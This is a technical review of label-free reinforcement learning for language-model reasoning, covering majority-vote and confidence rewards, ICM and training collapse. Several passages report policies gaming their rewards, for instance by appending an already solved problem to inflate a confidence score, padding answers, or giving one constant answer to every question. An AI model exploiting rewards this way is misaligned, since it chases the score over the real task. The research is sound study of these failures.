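Suppose the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. With enough samples, the correct answer gets the most votes even though most responses are wrong, and every response gets the same reward as it would with the reference answer. But because the top two answers are so close, the correct one wins the vote only about two-thirds of the time with 64 samples. It would take 1,000 samples to raise that above 96%.

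Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 25%. Drawing more samples makes it more certain that the most common answer will be wrong.

| Response | Share | Reward from the vote | Reward from the reference | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 45% | 1 | 0 | +1.11 | −0.65 |
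| Correct answer | 30% | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | +1.53 |
| Other wrong answers | 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.65 |

On its own, this question trains the policy to give the wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cycle that can follow, in which the popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some wrong votes generally cannot be identified or corrected without external supervision. The clearest case seems to be a wrong answer that the policy really favours, since its votes are indistinguishable from votes for a correct favourite.

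The vote also discards information about how the answers were distributed. A wrong answer with 45% of the votes gets the same reward whether the runner-up has 30% or 1%, though its lead is much less secure in the first case. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this loss of information its main objection to voting, and adds that the majority may reflect a systematic bias on complex problems.

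### Why a wrong vote still gives many correct rewards

The responses in the last row of the table received the correct reward even though the vote picked a wrong answer. They gave a different wrong answer, so they received 0. If the winning wrong answer has share $m$ and the correct answer has share $c$, the proportion of responses with the correct reward is $1 - m - c$. This is only 25% in the example, but it is 88% if the policy's answers are so scattered that the winner has 10% and the correct answer 2%.

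Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. When training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, began, the vote was right on 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks because this policy solves only about 13% of AIME problems per attempt. Giving every response a reward of 0 would be correct about 87% of the time and teach the policy nothing. GRPO also gives rare rewards the most weight, so the few incorrect rewards have an outsized effect on training. When a wrong answer with a 10% share wins the vote, each response containing it gets an advantage of +3, and each of the others gets −0.33. The cancellation of errors across a batch, which Wilson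 and colleagues measured, probably better explains why so many wrong votes do so little harm.

### What training on votes gained

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark and then measured its average accuracy over 16 responses per question (4 for the DeepSeek-R1 model). The table gives the percentages before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

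| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
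| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

Every model family gained on AMC and MATH-500, and the Qwen models mostly gained more than the Llama and Mistral models. Gains on GPQA were small. Wrong answers on GPQA are limited to a few options, so lucky hits are rarer, and many of its questions require knowledge that voting cannot supply.

A policy trained on its own votes can surpass its original majority answer. Wilson and colleagues note that on MATH-500, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 64 samples rose from 66.4% correct to 85.2% after training, and even its single responses then averaged above the original majority. Zuo and colleagues also trained this model on the same test questions with their true answers, which they treat as the practical ceiling, and found that TTRL came close to it. But that comparison tested the policy on questions it had trained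 on. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues described earlier, which used new test questions, training on true answers gave much better results.

Some of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a strangely small difference. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%. It seems likely that the untrained model often kept writing until it reached the limit, and that training on votes taught it to stop and state an answer. On the hardest problems, where this would help less, accuracy rose to only 39.2%.

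The same small model's results also illustrate sharpening. Its average AIME score over sampled responses rose from 7.7% to 15.8%. But with greedy decoding it scored 20.0% after training, the same score an earlier paper had reported for the untrained model.

TTRL was also sensitive to its settings. Runs on AIME failed when the temperature or batch size was unsuitable, and the policy's entropy (the spread of its token probabilities) stayed high throughout. Yang and colleagues report in *Co-RL* that longer runs end in collapse.

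### Confidence as the reward

Voting needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare. Confidence rewards need only the policy's token probabilities. In a method called Intuitor, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward each response $y$ by its self-certainty, which in full is:

$$r_{\text{cert}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j \in V} \log\bigl(|V|\,\pi(j \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

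Here $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary $V$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. GRPO uses these scores the same way it uses rewards of 0 and 1.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use the negative average entropy instead, in a method called RENT:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

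Self-certainty and entropy can rank the same predictions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens and natural logarithms:

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

The second row scores better on entropy because the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. The third row scores better on self-certainty. There the model splits most of its probability between two tokens, but it gives the other tokens less than in the second row. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the unlikely ones dominate the score.

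Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, also study reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which compares these methods, credits them with both a token-level version and one for whole answers. The entropy of the distribution over whole answers is $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$, so the natural reward for a single sampled answer is its log-probability,

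$$r_{\text{ans}}(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The token-level reward at this step is −0.33 whichever token the policy samples. The whole-answer reward is −0.11 for A and −2.30 for B, so it directly favours the more likely token.

The sharpening theory of Huang and colleagues uses the same self-reward. In practice, it tends to favor short answers because every term in the sum is zero or negative. When Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, both response length and accuracy dropped sharply. Dividing the sum by length led a smaller model to raise its reward by writing longer and longer answers.

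### What training on confidence gained

Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, without their answers, and tested on different problems. Each row gives accuracy in per cent on MATH test problems:

| Starting model | Untrained | Self-certainty | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 53.0 | – | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
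| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | – | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | – | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 49.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.2 | – | 37.4 |

The gains over the untrained models are clear, and they extend beyond Qwen to Meta's Llama and the fully open OLMo-2. Most differences between rewards are too small to rank them, because with 500 test problems each figure has a standard error of about two points. The model in the first row, which starts at 9.0%, initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of its gain must come from learning to respond coherently.

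Confidence has an advantage over a vote because its scores vary continuously, so the responses in a group almost never tie. With rewards of 0 and 1, many groups tie and produce no update. This may be why Intuitor learned faster at first. After ten updates, the smallest Qwen model had reached 36.8% with self-certainty and 29.6% with true answers.

Zhao and colleagues also claim that Intuitor transfers better to programming. Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on mathematics alone raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on true answers left it at 8.5%. This advantage is fragile. With a weaker penalty on drift from the starting model, Intuitor scored between 8.1% and 9.0%, and at 7 and 14 billion parameters the two methods scored within a point of each other.

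The method also needed careful setup. The original recipe failed on the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, so Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and take more samples. Llama-3.2-3B without instruction training never rose above its near-zero starting accuracy. The scores must also come from the current policy. When a frozen copy of the starting model supplied them, the policy learned after about 100 updates to inflate its reward by appending an already solved problem to its answer.

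Prabhudesai and colleagues report that entropy rewards improved results across model families on five mathematics and science benchmarks. They note that the largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that started at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. They also found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy rewards matched or beat reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. They also improved a larger Qwen model without any training by lowering its entropy while it generated text, which suggests that the model already had the ability.

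In head-to-head tests, Zhao and colleagues found entropy less stable than self-certainty. Their smallest Qwen model ended up printing a single character whatever the prompt, and with Qwen2.5-3B both rewards reached a similar peak, after which accuracy under the entropy reward steadily declined. (Random rewards severely damaged the same 3-billion-parameter model, so in this setting the gains did depend on the confidence scores.)

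Confidence can in principle be used to reward an essay, which has no final answer to vote on. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) report training three small models with RENT on open-ended instructions. Two language models then compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model. The trained model won 58.0% of comparisons for a pretrained Qwen model, but only 51.7% and 50.5% for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, where 50% means no change. Scoring responses by their probability under a different model did better, at 71.4%, 52.5% and 53.3%. These figures deserve some caution because Gorbett and Shirazi also write in their limitations section that they did not run RENT.

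### Labels that predict one another

TTRL looks for agreement among answers to one question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement among the labels of a whole dataset. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts from claims such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B" and searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

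$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently a pretrained model predicts each label $y_i$ given all the other labelled claims as examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. One claim in each pair must be true, but logic doesn't determine which. The pretrained model has learned something about what "harmless" means, so labeling the claims false, true, false, true makes each label easiest for it to predict from the others.

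No computer could try every labelling of a thousand claims, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds likeliest given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
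4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on.

At the published settings, $T$ starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. A change that lowers the score by two points therefore has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and about a 21% chance later, which lets the search recover from poor early choices. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

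Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The last column shows results for CCS, an older label-free method that searches a model's internal activations for a pattern that satisfies logical consistency.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
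| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

Without any examples, the pretrained models scored close to chance on the first three tasks. On the last, people scored only about 60%, so human labels would have been unreliable. On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one annotator per item, while the test used the majority label of four, so ICM beat noisy human labels rather than careful ones.

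Wen and colleagues also made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked worse. Random errors were the harmless kind in reinforcement learning, but here the model learned from labelled examples, mostly in its prompt. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels help because they match the model's own understanding of the task.

ICM finds only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. It did no better than chance on a test in which the better poem was always the one containing the word "sun", a preference no model could guess. Without the contradiction check, it could also give every claim the same label, which happened rarely on TruthfulQA but almost always on Alpaca.

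The largest experiment used ICM to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, using a variant of ICM that replaces examples in the prompt with fine-tuning. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels. The ICM model averaged 0.79 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. It beat a model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but fell behind the one trained on 5,000. Much of the difference came from two hard test sets, where that model scored 0.66 and most of the others were close to chance.

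Each reward model was then used to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained with the ICM reward model did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A stronger Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the scores measure that model's approval rather than users'. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

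A later theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), tries to explain why ICM works. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as ways of maximising coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. This means choosing the labelling with the shortest description under the pretrained model, a form of regularisation that guards against overfitting a small labelled set. The paper therefore calls the full training pipeline semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent labels uses no supervision. On this account, ICM fails the poem test because a rule about the word "sun" takes longer to describe than ordinary poetic quality, so a search without labels does not favour it.

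## Why does training on agreement or confidence collapse, and can that be predicted?

Training on votes or confidence often helps at first but collapses in longer runs, with accuracy sometimes falling almost to zero. He et al. explain this pattern with a theorem about majority voting, then track training with five label-free rewards until each one fails.

### How the majority share grows

Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's responses to a problem give the majority answer. Each update aims to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. If the update reaches that optimum, the new share is

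$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting share of 0.60, two updates raise the odds from 1.5 to 4.1 to 11.1. The last column shows a less popular answer that starts at 0.30.

| Updates | Majority answer | Less popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
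| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The formula does not include the reference answer, so the majority share grows in the same way whether or not the majority is right. If the majority is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 60% to 92% in two updates. If the less popular answer is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 6%.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. The probability of the majority answer then converges to 1, while the relative probabilities of the different responses that lead to it stay the same. If every update reaches the optimum, each one eventually multiplies the total probability of all other answers by $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 for $\beta = 1$. Real gradient steps cover much less of that distance. At a tenth of the distance per update, the factor is about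 0.94.

The proof also measures drift from the current policy, so the penalty resets after each update. Many implementations measure it from a fixed copy of the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, a fixed reference would hold the majority share at 0.80 however long training ran. Penalties used in practice are far too weak to do this. He et al. used no penalty in their default runs. When they tried $\beta = 0.005$, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

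They sketch a similar argument for rewards that rise with a response's probability, such as its average log-probability. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because both likely and unlikely responses can have token distributions that are far from uniform.

GRPO intensifies this process by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a weak majority a strong push. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that this can quickly entrench a wrong answer. If seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38, while the other gets −2.65. *JURY-RL* attributes the loss of variety in the policy's outputs to this penalty on disagreeing responses, which grows as agreement rises. The paper describes the penalty as unbounded, but in a group of $G$ responses it cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$.

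### When the leading answer is still undecided

He et al. tested the assumption that the majority answer stays stable on four problems, drawing 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. But their ordinary runs used eight responses per problem, and majority votes over so few responses are much less reliable.

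*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* bounds the probability that a majority vote picks the policy's less likely answer when a problem has two possible answers. For $m$ votes, the bound is $\exp(-2m(\rho - \tfrac12)^2)$, where $\rho$ is the probability that the policy gives the correct answer. If the policy splits 60:40 between the answers, the bound is about one in a billion for 1,024 votes. With eight votes, the less likely answer wins outright 17% of the time and ties another 23%.

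Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the second most likely answer ends up winning. Let $\zeta$ be the initial gap between the logits of the two leading answers (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), and let $\eta$ be the step size. If each answer's logit can move independently, then for small steps

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

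where $Y$ is a standard normal variable and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In their example, with ten possible answers and eight responses per step, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the same formula, a quarter of the step size would reduce this to about 15%.

In a real network the logits share parameters, so changing one answer's logit also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues measure this coupling before training and correct for it. They fixed their forecasts before training three models on multiple-choice questions. The forecasts predicted which answer a model would settle on for each question more accurately than a logistic model fitted to the outcomes. In all 1,792 questions where one answer reached 95% probability, that answer remained the most probable during further training.

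The leading answer can therefore change early, but it rarely changes once it has a large lead. These experiments used single-token answers with no written reasoning, so the forecasts may not carry over to long solutions. The forecasts also show only which answer is likely to win, not whether it is correct.

### Rise and fall

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on DAPO-17k, a set of roughly 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, using 32 responses per problem. Early on, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

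They then varied four settings for each of the five rewards. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but it lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used rewards computed for an earlier version of the policy. A higher sampling temperature delayed the decline but lowered the peak. Even in the most stable settings, training collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps.

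The rewards also failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response, which is a product over its tokens, made responses very short. The two entropy rewards, which average over tokens, made the policy pad its responses with repeated text. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly, and when tuned, neither collapsed within one pass.

He et al. conclude in one version of their paper that collapse is a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem, but in the conference version they conclude only that it may be. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because they varied the settings on one small model, and self-certainty with a drift penalty was an exception even there. A self-checking reward on an arithmetic puzzle also avoided this kind of collapse.

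He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, using its average log-probability as the reward. In 22 runs, training made the model more confident without changing whether its greedy answer was right. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. The outcome depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

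Training on a problem where the model favours a wrong answer can still help it on other problems. In six such runs, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. But its confidence already favoured the correct answer on both, and training on them directly had also changed its answers from wrong to right.

### One answer for every question

The theorem explains why agreement grows, but it does not predict a collapse in accuracy. If every problem kept its original majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would level off at the share of problems whose original majority was right. In the TTRL run on AIME 2024, that share started well above the accuracy of single responses, so a fall to nearly zero must involve something else.

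*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) identifies a likely cause of collapse from the outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DAPO with majority-vote rewards. After the collapse, the model wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question.

That behaviour maximises the reward. If the policy answers 12 to every question, all its responses agree and each earns a reward of 1. A policy that works through the problems will sometimes give different answers to the same question and earn less. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training will lead to the constant answer when it is easier to learn than the task. The majority answer then changes on every problem where the constant answer was not already the most common, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

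Before the collapse, average accuracy on three held-out competition sets roughly doubled with each of the three training sets. Training by voting on MATH or past AIME problems matched the peak accuracy of reinforcement learning on true answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy reached by training on true answers, and then declined. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

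Accuracy collapsed abruptly, and the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the same time. An engineer without labels could watch for such a jump, though accuracy may already be falling by then. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled validation set to decide when to stop.

Their step counts are hard to compare with those of He and colleagues because the batch sizes, algorithms and models differ. At 16 problems per step, 600 steps cover 9,600 problems, while 1,000 steps at 64 problems per step cover 64,000.

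An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the damage can spread through shared parameters even when the votes stay fixed. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, computed the majority-vote rewards once, and made 1,024 updates with those rewards. Agreement reached 100%, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. They present this as confirming the theorem's end point. The experiment does confirm that agreement grows, but the theorem doesn't explain why accuracy on other problems would fall to zero.

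### Why a few problems are safer than many

More training problems do not necessarily prevent collapse if the policy can raise its reward by ignoring the question. He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the policy never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

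They attribute this to local overfitting. With 32 problems, the policy sees each one 600 times and can memorise an answer to each without changing much else. Its KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems. GRPO is probably another reason, because it makes no update when all the responses in a group agree. The 32-problem run quickly reached almost complete agreement, so training nearly stopped by itself. With a large collection, the policy keeps meeting problems on which its responses disagree, and it can remove that disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

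Training can remain stable even when the votes are wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and received more than 40% of 64 votes. During the first steps, only one or two votes per batch matched the reference answer, and after 100 steps none did. Accuracy still rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, by at most about two and five percentage points respectively. The policy can't have learned the right answers to its training problems, so the improvement must have come from something more general.

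Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when training revisits the same prompts until their errors accumulate. The training problems here fit that prediction, since they all ended with wrong answers. On held-out problems, however, repeated training on a small set did less harm than training on a large supply of fresh problems. Errors cancel across a batch in single updates and short runs, but that doesn't rule out a later collapse.

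The small-set result makes test-time training look safer than general training. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers, accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady for 600 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When they used the same procedure on all of DAPO, accuracy rose and then collapsed. The largest safe training set is between 128 and 512 problems for this model and run length, and it could differ for others.

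### Predicting trouble from the collapse itself

He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from labelled training. They define the Model Collapse Step as the first step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those from true answers, drops below 1%. Wrong votes normally still produce many correct rewards, so accuracy can fall this low only when nearly every response gives a wrong answer and earns a reward for it.

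The table compares seven pretrained models. The third column gives the improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on the DAPO dataset with true answers. The last column gives pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 responses is right) minus single-response accuracy, both measured before training. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Collapse step | Gain from labelled training | pass@256 minus pass@1 |
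|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

Ranking the models by collapse step gives the same order as ranking them by gain from labelled training, apart from one tie. The rank correlation is 0.99, compared with 0.85 for pass@256. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the test needed 1.19 billion generated tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for labelled training. The order of the models stayed fairly stable under such settings.

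The evidence is promising but thin. It covers only seven models, five from Qwen and the rest from two other families, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Many measures of general strength might also produce a similar order, because the two models that collapsed first barely gained from labels and the one that lasted longest gained far more than any other.

He et al. describe reward accuracy as label-free, but it compares each reward with the reference answer. Someone without an answer key could instead watch for the majority-vote reward to approach 1, but this sign is ambiguous because the reward also approaches 1 when a policy settles safely on answers to a small set of problems.

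Hwang and colleagues cite two other early warnings. Lin and colleagues use changes in the leading answer to detect the period before a wrong majority becomes almost irreversible. Ding ranks runs by their risk of collapse, using measurements taken before training starts of how the questions share parameters.

### Which models can learn from their own votes?

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results for the same rewards. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics or science, with rewards based on true answers, self-certainty or majority votes. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra pretraining on mathematics. On science problems, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as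 its responses converged on a single output.

Their proposed explanation is how the model reasons before reinforcement learning starts. In experiments with true rewards on only eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward by step 55, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved much more on new problems. When a language model judged whether each written solution supported its final answer, many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics had reasoning that did not justify them, which suggests that Llama had memorised the answers.

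Rahman and colleagues tested this by preparing a pretrained Llama-3.2-3B in different ways. Fine-tuning on full reasoning traces let it improve with majority-vote rewards, while fine-tuning on final solutions to the same 43,500 problems did not. The effect was larger when they first continued pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. But the preparation depended on labels, because they kept only traces with correct final answers. They also used reference answers to choose training problems that each model could solve sometimes but not always.

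The two studies reach different conclusions about which models are robust. Rahman et al. found that the mathematics model took longer to reach its maximum reward than the general Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 302 steps against 170. In the collapse-step comparison, the mathematics model failed first, at 160 steps against 221. He et al. found the opposite order in another comparison with tuned settings. Training speed may reflect a model's preparation, but the order depends on the reward and the settings.

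The results for self-certainty conflict more sharply. Zhao and colleagues reported gains across three model families, and He and colleagues found that self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to degrade. Training length probably explains part of the difference. Tuning probably does too, since both groups adjusted their settings to suit the method.

For voting, the choice of problems may also matter. Zuo and colleagues improved Llama models by training them on the same small benchmarks they were tested on. Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 problems and tested on others. A training set of that size is already in the range where He and colleagues saw collapse. However, Shafayat and colleagues got large temporary gains from 12,000 MATH problems, using another mathematics-specialised Qwen model.

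None of these collapse studies tested models above 8 billion parameters, and even within that range the effect of size is unclear. He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to wrong rewards. Yet Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed last of all, and Qwen2.5-7B outlasted Qwen2.5-1.5B. In much larger models, the majority answer would probably be correct more often at the start, which could make the early gains bigger and longer-lasting, but the models would still earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

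## Would a meaningless reward or a single problem have given the same gains?

Many of the largest gains from rewards based on votes and confidence come from Qwen models tested on older mathematics benchmarks. Such a gain shows that training changed the policy, but not that the reward carried information about correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards that carried either no such information or misleading information. They used GRPO for 300 steps on a large collection of mathematics problems. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

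| Reward | Responses that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Those matching the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those matching a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything at all in the final-answer box | +13.8 |

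The random reward has $J = 0$, since right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn it, and the wrong-answer reward has a negative $J$. By the earlier analysis, neither should have helped, but random rewards worked even when each response had only a 0.1% chance of earning one. With 16 responses per problem, about 98.4% of groups contain no reward, so roughly one problem in a batch of 64 produces an update.

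The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong-answer and format rewards. OLMo2-7B improved only with true answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with true answers and majority votes, so on that model, at least, majority votes helped when meaningless rewards did not. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and with few exceptions, only Qwen models gained. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains on Llama too, but the replication kept the original settings without tuning them for each new model.

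### A change of solution style

Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and had to predict its output. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (The paper also gives 35.0% and 29% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

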